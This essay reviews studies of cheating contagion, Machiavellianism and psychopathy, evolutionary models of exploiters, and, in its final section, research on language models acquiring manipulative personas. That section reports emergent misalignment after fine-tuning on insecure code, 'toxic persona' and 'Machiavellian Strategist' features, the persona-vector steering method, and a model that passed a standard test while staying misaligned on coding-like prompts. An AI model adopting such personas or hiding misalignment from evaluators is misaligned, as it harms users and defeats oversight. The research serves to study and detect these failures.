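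An honest opener benefits from a dishonest matcher. Under the payoffs of the original die task, an opener who reports every roll truthfully earns on average €0.58 a round with an honest matcher and €3.50, six times as much, with one who always reports a match. Some honest openers may not have suspected anything, although that becomes harder to believe with every double. The sales manager's office presumably contained people like this, who never signed a false date but didn't ask why their team bonus went up. Such people remove one of the risks of cheating, that honest people might walk away, even though they aren't exploitative in any ordinary sense.

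The experiment also suggests a reason to be careful with evidence that dishonesty spreads from person to person. If liars seek each other out, dishonest people will end up together even if none of them made the others dishonest. The study of merged financial advisory firms largely avoids this problem.

Honest people can do things other than free ride. Gross and De Dreu first measured how willing people were to follow a pointless rule. Participants sorted 30 balls into two buckets, earning 5 cents for each ball in the blue bucket and 10 cents for each in the yellow, and read that "the rule is to put the balls in the blue bucket". Although nobody enforced the rule and following it earned them less, people put an average of 22 balls in the blue bucket. Those who followed the rule more closely tended to report lower die rolls about a week later (a correlation of −.29 among 65 people).

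In a second experiment, with 118 people, Gross and De Dreu paired high and low rule-followers for the die task, with the players swapping roles after each round. Pairs with at least one high rule-follower cheated together less. On Leib and colleagues' scale, two rule-followers scored 16 per cent and two rule-violators 41 per cent. The game and the money were the same for everyone, so the difference came from the people. Contrary to the bad-apple proverb, the honest member restrained the dishonest one. This was possible partly because a matcher who refuses to lie removes most of the opener's profit. An honest colleague whose agreement nobody needs would have much less power.

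### One cheater in the room

*Contagion and differentiation in unethical behavior* (Gino, Ayal and Ariely, 2009) reports the best-known experiment on a single cheater's influence. An actor posing as a participant finished a task impossibly quickly and left with the maximum reward. The other participants reportedly cheated more if the actor belonged to their own group and less if he belonged to a rival group. In a second experiment, the actor only asked a question about cheating, and participants cheated less.

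Both confederates showed equally well that cheating paid and went unpunished, so participants who were only weighing costs and benefits should have reacted to both the same way. Gino and colleagues concluded, plausibly, that people were responding to norms. On this account, people take cheating by a member of their own group as a sign of how "we" behave, but distance themselves from an outsider who cheats.

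Nobody outside the project can check the paper's results, because no data are available for reproducing them. Both of Gino's co-authors on the paper told Many Co-Authors, a website that records who collected and who holds the data behind her joint papers, that they had never had the raw data for either experiment. One said that Gino took part in collecting the data, and the other didn't know whether she had. The paper is therefore weak evidence by itself, though this doesn't establish that the data were false.

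Many Co-Authors also lists other work with related findings. The closest match is a 2022 study by Vives, Cikara and FeldmanHall, which reported that immoral behaviour by a member of one's own group encouraged more of it, as long as it was not too extreme, whereas the same behaviour by an outsider made people behave better. Aksoy and Palma found in 2019 that people cheated more when members of their own group could see them than when outsiders could, but this concerns the effect of being watched, not of watching others. A much older experiment by Robert Cialdini and colleagues found that seeing someone drop litter in a clean place made people litter less. None of these studies repeated the 2009 experiments.

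The simpler claim, that people copy cheats, has better independent support. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *The Contagion of Unethical Behavior and Social Learning*, put 162 students into groups of nine. One member earned money by doing tedious sums, and the other eight decided in turn whether to take some of it. In each period, there was a 50 per cent chance that everyone who took money would be fined. Before deciding, each of the eight saw what earlier members had done and got a private hint about the fine that was right 70 per cent of the time.

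With a fine of twice the amount taken, taking the money pays if the chance of escaping the fine is above two thirds. If the first two people take it, that suggests both had encouraging hints. If the third person has a discouraging hint, it cancels out one of theirs and leaves a 70 per cent chance of escaping the fine, so it pays to ignore the hint and take the money. Everyone after that can reason in the same way. Some copying is therefore rational, even for people with no interest in norms. But the students relied on other people's choices more than on their own hints, whereas people in neutral versions of such games tend to trust their own information too much. Chen and colleagues think the students wanted an excuse to take the money and used other people's theft as one.

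The same kind of learning could explain some of the fraud that spread among the advisers. It also suggests a remedy, since a slightly higher fine for early followers was enough to suppress the spread in simulations based on the experiment.

### Person against situation

*The individual and situational factors predicting unethical behaviour in the workplace* (Evans, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) measured Machiavellianism alongside the influence of managers and colleagues, which none of the experiments above did. It was a large-scale repeat of two influential experiments from 1996 that had used only 138 and 154 students. Reviewers approved the methods before the researchers collected the data, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

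The direct replication had 2,218 students from 26 research groups across Britain. They filled in a short Machiavellianism scale and then imagined working at an advertising firm and handing in a travel expense report. In one version, a friend at work laughs at them for reporting what they really spent and explains which items to inflate, while in another he warns them to be careful. The versions also varied in whether the boss's own expenses looked honest or padded and whether the job was pleasant or miserable. The students then said how likely they were to inflate their claim.

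Machiavellianism correlated with this intention at .29, compared with .07 for the dishonest boss and .06 for the dishonest friend. The trait accounted for about 8 per cent of the variance, while the boss and the friend each accounted for less than half of one per cent.

This apparently clear advantage for personality over the situation comes from an uneven comparison. The situation was a paragraph about an imaginary friend, with no money at stake and no colleague to disappoint, while the trait score reflected dispositions the students already had in real life. Machiavellianism also correlated at −.39 with the tendency to give socially desirable answers. People who readily admit to cynicism may also readily admit that they would pad their expenses, so candour could account for part of the result.

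In the other part of the project, 1,747 employed people, mostly in Britain, answered questions about their actual workplaces. They completed the full MACH-IV, rated how ethically their manager behaved and reported how often they saw colleagues treat employees unethically. One to four weeks later, they reported how often they had done any of 17 unethical things at work in the past year.

| Correlation with unethical intentions or behaviour | Imagined firm (2,218 students) | Real workplaces (1,747 employees) |
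|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | .29 | .30 |
| Unethical manager | .07 | .19 |
| Unethical peers | .06 | .30 |

When the colleagues were real rather than imaginary, peers mattered as much as personality. This was still true when Evans and colleagues put all the predictors into one statistical model. Machiavellianism and peers each had a standardised weight of .24, while the manager's weight fell to almost zero. Managers could still matter, because people with unethical managers also tended to have unethical peers. If a bad manager works through the team, as the sales manager did, such a model could easily show little or no effect of the manager.

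The figures from real workplaces also have problems, starting with the fact that they are all self-reported. The study was longitudinal in that people answered two questionnaires, but the second covered the previous twelve months, so most of the misconduct it recorded came before the first. People who cheat may also notice others' cheating more, or exaggerate it to excuse themselves. Evans and colleagues did not control for psychopathy. The whole model, which also included gender, job satisfaction and beliefs about luck and control, explained only 16 per cent of the variance in behaviour, so neither personal traits nor workplace conditions predict well who will cheat.

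### When the situation brings out the trait

Evans and colleagues did not test whether personality and situation interact, for example whether a dishonest boss has more effect on Machiavellian employees. The economic game gives good reason to expect that they do, since high Machiavellians gave more when somebody could punish them.

In an office, leaders do most of the punishing and rewarding. Evans and colleagues cite evidence that abusive supervision activates Machiavellian tendencies. In *Angels and Demons*, Belschak, Den Hartog and De Hoogh (2018) studied ethical leadership by surveying 159 pairs of leaders and followers. By their definition, ethical leaders set an example, talk about standards, reward good conduct and punish bad. Under leaders who did little of this, the more Machiavellian employees helped colleagues less, hid more knowledge from them and used more emotional manipulation.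 Under highly ethical leaders, these differences did not appear.

A single survey of this kind can't rule out that a leader looks ethical because the employees behave well. Manara, van Gils and colleagues (2020), in *Corruption, Fast or Slow?*, therefore combined a field study with an experiment. In both, ethical leadership was associated with less corruption among followers. The effect was strongest for highly Machiavellian followers in the field study, as Belschak and colleagues would expect, but for those low in Machiavellianism in the experiment. So ethical leadership probably reduces corruption, but it is unclear whether it works best on highly Machiavellian people.

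The broadest version of the interaction view is a theory that Padilla, Hogan and Kaiser published in 2007. They argued that destructive leaders can do little without willing followers and weak institutions. The sales manager had both: a junior who wanted approval and an accounts department where one clerk could accept a false date. The theory is hard to test on famous scandals, because would-be destructive leaders who are stopped early rarely become famous. But the die task illustrates it on a small scale. An opener who always reports a six makes six euros a round with a willing matcher and, on average, one euro with an honest one.

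## The view that exploitation persists because it pays while it is rare

Some evolutionary researchers argue that exploitation succeeds only while it is rare, which would explain why exploiters haven't taken over even though they often come out ahead. An exploiter surrounded by trusting people does well, but exploiters who keep running into each other do badly, so their numbers settle at a low level without falling to zero. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, meaning that a strategy's success depends on how common it is. Most of the research concerns psychopathy, and less of it concerns Machiavellianism.

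### Mealey's two kinds of sociopath

The best-known version of this view comes from the psychologist Linda Mealey. In *The sociobiology of sociopathy* (1995), she tried to combine what was known about how antisocial people develop with an evolutionary explanation of why they exist. She used "sociopath" broadly, to include people whom other researchers call psychopaths. She cites estimates that sociopaths make up 3 to 4 per cent of men and under 1 per cent of women, but about 20 per cent of American prisoners.

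Mealey's argument starts with the social emotions, such as guilt, shame and affection. In a single deal with a stranger, a person can often gain more by cheating than by being honest. But where people meet repeatedly and can choose whom to deal with, a known cheat soon runs out of partners. A reputation for honesty is therefore valuable, and most people can only get one by being honest most of the time. On this account, which Mealey takes from Robert Frank and Jack Hirshleifer, the social emotions keep people honest when a quick gain tempts them. These emotions are also hard to hide, so others can use them to judge whom to trust.

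Once people rely on such signals, anyone who can fake them can gain trust without acting with restraint. Honest people then get better at detecting cheats, while cheats get better at seeming honest. Mealey expects neither side to win, so a small number of cheats remain, and their success depends on conditions at the time.

Mealey thinks evolution has produced two kinds of sociopath. Primary sociopaths lack the social emotions largely because of their genes, and they exploit people in almost any setting. Every culture should have a small, fairly constant share of them. Secondary sociopaths have a weaker predisposition and turn to exploitation because of their upbringing, especially if poverty, a disrupted family or poor social skills left them unable to compete honestly. Their share should rise and fall with social conditions. She thinks many other people have a milder form of the same disposition,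 which appears only when antisocial behaviour benefits them more, as it might for a fairly ordinary manager with a badly designed bonus.

For the genetic part, she relies on studies of twins and adopted children. Reviews of the twin studies put the heritability of repeated property crime at about 0.60, meaning that genetic differences accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation between people. In several adoption studies, children with both a criminal biological parent and a badly disturbed adoptive home were far more likely to become criminals than children with only one of these risks. The combined effect of the two risks was larger than the sum of their separate effects.

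### From the prisoner's dilemma to Chicken

Mealey used a game called the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each decide whether to cooperate or to defect, meaning to cheat the other. *Propensity to Punish in High Psychopathy may Promote Cooperation* (Balbuena, Kolla and Logan, 2026) uses a version in which two cooperators get 2.5 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, he gets 5 and his partner gets nothing. Defecting therefore earns more than cooperating whether the partner cooperates (5 instead of 2.5) or defects (1 instead of 0), so in a single round defectors earn more however many of them there are. If successful strategies spread, defection spreads until no cooperators are left, rather than stopping at 3 or 4 per cent.

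The psychologist Andrew Colman made this objection in *Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken, and mixed-strategy evolutionary equilibria* (1995), a commentary published with Mealey's article. He accepted her general idea but argued that the two-person game was wrong for it. He proposed a game of Chicken that members of a whole population play in random pairs. Chicken is named after a dare in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses face. A crash is much worse than losing face, so the best response to a driver who won't swerve is to give way.

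Suppose that two people want a prize worth V, and that a clash over it costs C. If both are exploiters, they clash, and each gets (V − C)/2 on average. If an exploiter meets a cooperator, the exploiter gets V and the cooperator gets 0. Two cooperators share the prize and get V/2 each. If p is the share of exploiters in the population, the average payoffs are:

exploiter = p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V

cooperator = (1 − p)V/2

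The exploiter's advantage is the difference between the two payoffs, which simplifies to (V − pC)/2. It is positive when p is below V/C and negative when p is above it. If V is less than C, the population therefore settles at p = V/C.

With V = 2 and C = 40, the stable share of exploiters is 5 per cent. At that share, an exploiter gets 2 in 95 per cent of meetings and −19 in the other 5 per cent, which averages 0.95. A cooperator gets 1 in 95 per cent of meetings and nothing in the rest, which also averages 0.95. If exploiters fell to 2 per cent of the population, they would average 1.58 and cooperators 0.98, so exploitation would spread again. At 10 per cent, exploiters would average −0.10 and cooperators 0.90, so exploitation would decline.

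The table shows what happens when clashes become cheaper and the prize stays at 2.

| Cost of a clash (C) | Stable share of exploiters | Average payoff for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5% | 0.95 |
| 10 | 20% | 0.80 |
| 4 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 100% | 0 |

The population is worse off when exploiters lose little by clashing, because they then have little to fear from each other. Suppose two sales managers both claim the same client. Many more managers will risk such a dispute if the firm just splits the commission than if it is likely to fire them both.

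Colman and Wilson (1997), in *Antisocial personality disorder*, extended the population game and found that, with suitable payoffs, the share of exploiters matches the known prevalence of the disorder. The match is weak evidence, because nobody has measured V or C for human life, and a modeller can get a 5 per cent share of exploiters by choosing C = 40, as above. They also found that exploiters must be rare when they gain far less from a cooperator than the cooperator loses, as when a thief breaks a car window to take some coins.

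Selection in the model may be biological, or it may be social, if people copy whatever seems to work. Colman and Wilson point out that in the social case, others will take the places of any exploiters whom society removes. In the example, cutting the share of exploiters from 5 to 1 per cent raises the average payoff of the remaining exploiters from 0.95 to 1.79, compared with 0.99 for cooperators. A firm that fired the sales manager but kept the bonus scheme would still reward the next person who behaved the same way. The social version could also apply to learning in artificial agents, since it doesn't require genes.

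The equations don't determine who does the exploiting. For example, five per cent of people might exploit at every opportunity, or everyone might do so one time in twenty. Balbuena and colleagues favour a view closer to the second, in which antisocial acts are rare but the people who commit them needn't be a separate group.

### What high scorers do in experiments

If psychopathy is an exploitative strategy, people who score high on it should defect more in laboratory games. Testori, Harris and colleagues (2019), in *The effect of psychopathy on cooperative strategies in an iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe earlier results as inconsistent. One of the first studies did not find that high-scoring men defected more. A later one found that high scorers cooperated less, but only among men, and a study of male prisoners also found that high scorers cooperated less.

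In their own experiment, Testori and colleagues had 192 participants each run an imaginary electronics shop for 30 rounds, choosing between the standard price (cooperation) and a sale price (defection). The competitor was a computer that retaliated only after two defections in a row. Fearless dominance correlated negatively with cooperation (−.17), almost the same figure as in the ring experiment with groups of students. Self-centred impulsivity was unrelated to cooperation, and the link with coldheartedness was too weak to be significant. Testori and colleagues estimated that about 55 per cent of players followed a strategy of always defecting, and none of the psychopathic traits clearly predicted which players did so.

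High scorers may be selective about when they defect. In *The strategy of psychopathy*, Gervais and colleagues (2013) started from the idea that clinical psychopaths defect unconditionally, while people with milder traits might defect only on those who are worth little as future partners. Strangers talked to each other and then played a prisoner's dilemma. According to a companion paper, *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, people high in primary psychopathy (callousness and manipulation) were less likely to cooperate with someone who had often interrupted them, or when the pair had not found something in common, such as a mutual friend or the same degree subject.

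The researchers interpret this as selective defection against partners of low value. The finding fits the idea of a strategy well, but interruptions and shared acquaintances are only indirect measures of a partner's future value. A participant might also defect out of annoyance at being interrupted, or cooperate because a mutual friend could hear about a defection.

Balbuena and colleagues tested whether psychopathic play could spread. They chose 31 high-scoring and 29 low-scoring male students, who played 40 rounds with the same partner, using the payoffs given earlier. High scorers did not defect significantly more. They defected without provocation 42 per cent of the time, and low scorers 45 per cent. But after a partner defected, high scorers defected 78 per cent of the time and low scorers 68 per cent. Balbuena and colleagues suggest that this readiness to punish may deter defection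 and so promote cooperation.

They did not measure deterrence, and some of their results count against it. Players were more likely to defect after a partner had defected, so retaliation tended to bring more retaliation. If the threat of retaliation worked, pairs of high scorers should have cooperated best, but they defected at least as much as pairs of low scorers. Mixed pairs defected less than the others, which is the strongest result in favour of deterrence, although it could have other causes. The stakes were also tiny, with each point worth one cent and the average player winning about 74 cents on top of a fixed payment.

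The claim that psychopathy earned players more points needs similar care, because the unadjusted totals were almost identical, at 73.5 points for high scorers and 74.0 for low scorers. After adjusting for the players' choices and the type of pair, Balbuena and colleagues estimate that high scorers earned about half a point more per round than low scorers, and about one point less when both partners were high scorers. Frequency dependence would produce that pattern.

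Next, the researchers turned the students' average rates of defection into computer strategies and let the more successful ones multiply. The simulated population began with 90 per cent low scorers, 5 per cent high scorers and 5 per cent players of tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. Tit-for-tat drove out both student strategies in all 50 runs. In a second version, they made tit-for-tat less reliable, so that it defected without provocation 15 per cent of the time and failed to retaliate against 15 per cent of defections. This time the high scorers' strategy drove out the other two in all 50 runs.

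Neither outcome is a stable minority of exploiters. Over 40 rounds, the high scorers' strategy averaged 81 points against the low scorers' strategy and 75 against itself. The low scorers' strategy averaged 80 against itself and 74 against the high scorers' strategy. The high scorers' strategy is therefore one point ahead in any mix of the two, so its advantage does not shrink as it becomes common. The simulations show that a small drop in the reliability of cooperators can decide which strategy wins. They did not include cleverer exploitative strategies, such as extortion, which ties an opponent's gains to larger gains for oneself.

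### Reputation, choice of partner and punishment

In the game of Chicken above, cooperators always give way to exploiters, so only other exploiters can harm an exploiter. Real groups can also penalise exploitation. Suppose that an exploiter who takes the prize from a cooperator later loses an amount f on average, through a fine, a damaged reputation or customers who stay away. As long as f is less than V/2, the stable share of exploiters becomes (V − 2f)/(C − 2f). With V = 2 and C = 40, a penalty of 0.5 cuts the share from 5 per cent to about 2.6 per cent. Making clashes worse would have the same effect only if C rose to 78. A penalty of 1 removes exploiters altogether, because an exploiter then gains no more by taking the prize from a cooperator than by sharing it. The formula leaves out what cooperators lose by imposing the penalty, which could be a lot for a junior employee facing a manager.

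Cooperators can also refuse to deal with exploiters, but only if they know who the exploiters are. In the small-talk study, people could not accurately guess which strangers would defect, and their guesses did not agree with each other. Avoiding exploiters therefore probably depends on a record of what people have done that is still available when they move to a new group, and the sales manager's new employer had no such record.

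Exploitation should be harder in small communities. Ene, Wong and Salali (2022), in *Is it good to be bad?*, describe mobile hunter-gatherers who live in camps of 30 to 40 people, make decisions by consensus and ostracise those who do not cooperate. They expect psychopathic traits to be a disadvantage there and more useful in large, competitive societies where people often deal with strangers. Nobody has measured psychopathy in a small-scale society, so this remains a prediction. Ene and colleagues also cite a finding that 3.9 per cent of 203 corporate professionals met the clinical cut-off for psychopathy, compared with about 1 per cent of the general population. That is only about eight people, so it is weak evidence for a theory of modern business.

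The threat of punishment made high Machiavellians more generous in the economic game discussed earlier, but psychopathic people may respond to it less. In *Selective Fair Behavior as a Function of Psychopathic Traits*, people imagined dividing money, and those high in primary psychopathy offered strangers less even when the strangers could punish them. *Mediating role of attenuated physiological arousal* also linked primary psychopathy to more unfair choices, whether or not the partner could take revenge, and to weaker bodily arousal while making them. A threat that causes little fear may do little to change behaviour, so penalties might restrain a group's Machiavellian members more than its psychopathic ones.

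Mealey's distinction between the two types similarly suggests that primary sociopaths cheat in a fixed way while secondary ones adjust to their situation. Gillespie, Mitchell and colleagues (2013), in *Exaggerated Intergroup Bias in Economical Decision Making Games*, tested this with 60 students who played two games, dividing imaginary sums of £10 with people supposedly from their own university or another one. Students high in secondary traits favoured their own university more, as the researchers had predicted, but those high in primary traits did not make significantly lower offers to either group in either game. The sample had only 10 men and fairly low psychopathy scores, so it may have included few people of the kind Mealey described.

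### Genes and children

In *The sociopathy of sociobiology*, the behavioural geneticist Wim Crusio (1995) argues that Mealey's reasoning is flawed from the start, because one trait in one population cannot have two different evolutionarily stable strategies. An evolutionarily stable strategy is one that rivals cannot displace once most of the population follows it, and it can be a mixture of behaviours. If two mechanisms are at work, primary and secondary sociopathy should be two independent traits, yet Mealey places them on a single continuum.

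Mealey's two types could still form a single equilibrium, because the worked example fixes the total amount of exploitation at 5 per cent but allows any combination of people to supply it. Primary sociopaths could account for two percentage points and secondary ones for the other three. But then the game gives no reason to expect two types, since one type or ten would fit equally well. It is also unclear why the fixed type would survive, because someone who exploited others only when it benefited them should do better than someone who always did it. Ene and colleagues cite critics who argue that natural selection has made humans flexible for much this reason.

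Crusio's objections to the genetic evidence are harder to answer. Mealey treats physiological differences, such as low arousal in some boys who later became delinquent, as signs of a genetic cause, but upbringing affects physiology too. Twin and adoption studies can't fully separate genes from conditions in the womb and in early childhood. Even a heritability of 0.60 leaves a large role for the environment. Ene and colleagues report that later studies put the heritability of psychopathy at 40 to 60 per cent, and they think genes mostly make people vulnerable to it. A trait can also be heritable without natural selection having favoured it. A later commentary by Crusio (2004), *The sociobiology of sociopathy: An alternative hypothesis*, argues that at least one other hypothesis explains Mealey's data equally well.

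Frequency-dependent selection is easiest to see in animals with separate types. Among bluegill sunfish, large males guard nests while small "sneaker" males mate quickly and leave. Mealey, in *Primary sociopathy (psychopathy) is a type, secondary is not*, claimed support for a similar division in humans. But Ene and colleagues, like most workplace researchers, treat psychopathy as a matter of degree. This is a serious problem for the idea that cheats are a separate class, but less of a problem for the version of the game in which everybody exploits some of the time.

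The evolutionary argument also requires exploiters to leave enough descendants, and the evidence on this is poor. Mealey said that sociopaths had relatively high reproductive success. In Ene and colleagues' review, some studies found that people with more psychopathic traits had more children, some found fewer, and others found a positive link only for interpersonal traits, such as charm and manipulation. Psychopathic traits, especially impulsive and antisocial ones, were also associated with more illness and earlier death in both the people who had them and their children. Many of the studies counted sexual partners or measured interest in casual sex, neither of which shows how many children someone will have.

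Money and promotion are also not the same as reproductive success, since the sales manager may do well at work and have no children. This doesn't matter for the social version of the argument, provided that colleagues notice the promotion and learn from it.

### Adaptation or disorder

Psychiatrists have usually treated psychopathy as a disorder. In Jerome Wakefield's influential definition, a mental disorder is a harmful dysfunction, meaning that a mental mechanism fails to do what it evolved to do and society regards the result as harmful. Psychopathy is plainly harmful, so the dispute is about whether it involves such a failure.

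Pullman, Refaie and colleagues (2021), in *Is Psychopathy a Mental Disorder or an Adaptation?*, used handedness to test whether psychopathy is a disorder. Infections, birth complications and other disturbances of early brain development seem to make people more likely to be left-handed or to have no clear preference. People with schizophrenia, for example, are left-handed more often than healthy people. If psychopathy comes from similar disturbances, psychopaths should also be right-handed less often than other people. Pullman and colleagues pooled 16 studies and found no such difference in the general population, among offenders or among psychiatric patients.

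They conclude that the results don't support the disorder account and partly support the adaptive one. The first conclusion is reasonable, although handedness is a very noisy sign of problems in the brain and a disorder could have causes that don't affect handedness. The second is weaker, because we would expect normal brain development if psychopathy were an adaptation, but also if callous people were simply at one end of ordinary human variation, with no special strategy behind their callousness.

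Pullman and colleagues also see little evidence for Mealey's secondary type. A bad family environment generally predicts conduct problems in young people, but those who are already callous and unemotional have such problems whatever their families are like. Callousness may still depend on upbringing. Ene and colleagues describe a study of 561 adoptive families in which antisocial behaviour in the biological mother predicted callous traits in her child at 27 months, but less strongly when the adoptive mother praised and encouraged the child a lot.

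Among offenders, higher scores on the interpersonal and emotional side of psychopathy tended to go with more right-handedness, and higher scores on the behavioural side with less. These were only tendencies, but they resemble the findings on health and fertility, where impulsive, antisocial behaviour accounted for most of the disadvantages and charm and manipulation for most of the possible benefits. So "psychopathy" may combine a way of exploiting people that sometimes benefits the exploiter with a lack of self-control that rarely does. If so, the exploiters who benefit would be hard to tell from Machiavellians. To find out, researchers would have to score the two sides separately in people who have finished having children, and do so outside the Western, industrialised samples that supply nearly all the data so far.

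## The view that language models take such traits from human text

AI agents could pick up exploitative habits from human writing, even though they have no genes or childhood. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, a language model learns to predict text from a huge collection, most of it written by humans. The collection includes novels about con artists, forum posts about office feuds, and the works of Machiavelli. A model will better predict what a manipulative sales manager says to a junior colleague if it has learned how manipulative people talk and what they want. Developers then train the model further to behave as a helpful assistant, but it can still write as other characters.

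On this view, a model forms internal representations of manipulative characters from human writing during pre-training, and a small intervention can then make one of them control its behavior. There is good evidence that a small intervention can do this, but the evidence that the characters come from human writing is more indirect.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on about 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security hole. The model then gave malicious advice on subjects other than programming, and sometimes argued for enslaving humans. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces bad behaviour in general. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear when they used secure code, or when the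 data presented the insecure code as educational. So insecure code alone was not enough. The effect seems to have depended on the kind of assistant the answers implied, one that would put a security hole in someone's program without mentioning it.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same result with wrong advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Asked for quick ways to make money, a GPT-4o model trained to give bad car advice suggested robbing a bank or starting a Ponzi scheme. Rewarding a model for wrong answers had the same effect. A reward is a single number and carries no information about how villains behave, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the model could already imitate one before this training. Some of the rewarded models mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

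The researchers looked for this character inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into a very large number of "features", many of which respond to a recognisable kind of text. They compared the features before and after fine-tuning, then strengthened or weakened those that had become more active to see how the model's answers changed. The feature with the strongest effect responded most to quotations from morally dubious characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comic villain, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. They suggest that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens whatever makes bad advice more likely, including characters who give it, and that the model also takes on those characters' other habits.

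The effect is more reliable in some models than in others. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and found increases on all six of its tests, with the largest, 23.1 percentage points, for deception, but it found inconsistent results across open models of many sizes. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that insecure code lowered alignment in all four of the large models it tested. Part of the variation may depend on the model's state before fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to partly predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards.

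The change appears easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated it by training on 120 examples of secure code. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a version of GPT-4o trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. It gave almost no misaligned answers on the standard test, so a developer who ran only that test would have thought the problem solved. When the prompt resembled the original coding data, however, the model still gave a substantial number of misaligned answers on two of the eight questions.

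### Persona vectors

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced a simpler way of finding characters in 2025. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the method and adapt it. Researchers have a model answer the same questions in two ways, for example once as an evil character and once as a harmless one. They record the model's activations at one layer, average them over each set of answers and subtract:

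persona vector = average activation (evil) − average activation (harmless)

To steer the model, they add a multiple of this vector to its activations while it writes:

new activation = old activation + strength × persona vector

If a user asked what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet, an assistant would normally suggest returning it, but in the evil persona it might suggest keeping the cash and returning the wallet empty.

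Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied when these vectors form, using OLMo-3, an open model whose developers have published copies from many stages of its training. A working "evil" vector was present after 0.22 per cent of pre-training, long before the developers trained the model to be an assistant. Vectors from early copies also steered the finished assistant, although the earliest usable ones had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones (1 would mean the same direction). A later stage of training, which teaches the model to favour some answers over others, made the evil persona harder to bring out but did not remove it.

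This is the best evidence that such characters come from pre-training, although the "evil" persona is cruder than a Machiavellian who waits and protects a reputation. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), activity along the evil direction also correlated with how evil a model's answers were. Self-interest is closer to exploitation than cruelty is, and it may be harder to induce. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that steering a model towards self-interest had little effect even at high strength, and attributes this to safety training.

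### Do the characters come from human writing?

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tested the link to human text more directly. They fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, after which between 17 and 35 per cent of the models' answers to open-ended questions were misaligned. They then picked out 25 to 39 features per model that had shifted and looked relevant, and steered the original models with each. About one in five of these features could produce misalignment by itself, while randomly chosen features almost never did. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the strongest feature was labelled "Machiavellian Strategist" and made 16 per cent of the answers misaligned. Another language model wrote the labels by summarising the text that activates each feature, so the label is not a measure of Machiavellianism.

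Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for the ones that most activated these features. They found descriptions of villains on fan sites, stories of domination and coercive control, and sarcastic opinion pieces. This fits the idea that models learn manipulative characters from human writing.

But fine-tuning on the documents themselves produced little misalignment. For three of the features, the researchers took 1,000 of the most relevant documents, cleaned them up and presented them as an assistant's answers to prompts. At most 4.6 per cent of any resulting model's answers were misaligned, and about a third of that model's answers were incoherent. When GPT-4o mini wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same documents, fine-tuning on those raised the highest figure to 10.4 per cent, with under 10 per cent of answers incoherent. For the model that reached 10.4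 per cent, questions and answers inspired by random documents produced only 4.0 per cent, so the villainous content mattered too.

Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches a character the model already knows to the role of assistant. If so, fine-tuning on a web page about a villain would do little, because the page only adds to what the model knows about villains, whereas a villainous answer to a user's question shows the assistant behaving like one. This is plausible, but the experiment can't establish where the model learned the character. The web documents were a stand-in for the models' unpublished training data, and text can activate a feature without having taught it to the model. Someone would need to remove this kind of writing before pre-training and see whether the same intervention still worked, which Vetter and colleagues could not afford to do.

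### Fine-tuning on personality questionnaires

Lulla and colleagues trained seven models directly on items from the Dark Triad questionnaires. The models were all older than the leading models of 2026: four versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, two of Google's Gemini Flash models and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each training example asked how the model would respond to a questionnaire item, and the answer was always "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree", whichever gave the higher score for the trait.

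The Machiavellian training set had 36 items, 20 from the MACH-IV and 16 from another scale. The narcissistic set had 40 and the psychopathic set 64. Lulla and colleagues had to drop 20 of the psychopathy items for OpenAI's models because of the company's usage rules. A fourth, "dark" set combined all three. In each full set, half of the answers agreed with the items and half disagreed, so a model could not learn the trait by agreeing with everything. The researchers also made four "light" sets with the answers reversed. Fine-tuning seven models on each of the eight sets produced 56 variants.

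The researchers tested every variant five times on different material, including the SD3, which shares no items with the training sets. The table gives average SD3 scores on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Training | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.73 | 2.65 | 2.16 |
| Machiavellian | 4.22 | 3.60 | 3.86 |
| Narcissistic | 3.81 | 3.69 | 3.36 |
| Psychopathic | 3.96 | 3.44 | 3.58 |
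| All three | 3.99 | 3.76 | 3.57 |

All the dark variants scored highest on Machiavellianism, whichever trait they had been trained on. Lulla and colleagues suggest that Machiavellianism may be a default strategic profile for language models. But the SD3's Machiavellianism items may just be easier to agree with, since ordinary people also score higher on them than on the psychopathy items, and so did the models before any training. Psychopathy scores rose the most with training in every dark variant, and the Machiavellian set raised them more than the psychopathic set did. The training seems to have made the models more callous in general, with little control over which trait they acquired. Psychologists have also had trouble separating the two traits in people.

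The light variants moved the other way. Their average across the whole SD3 was 1.89, compared with about 2.5 for the original models.

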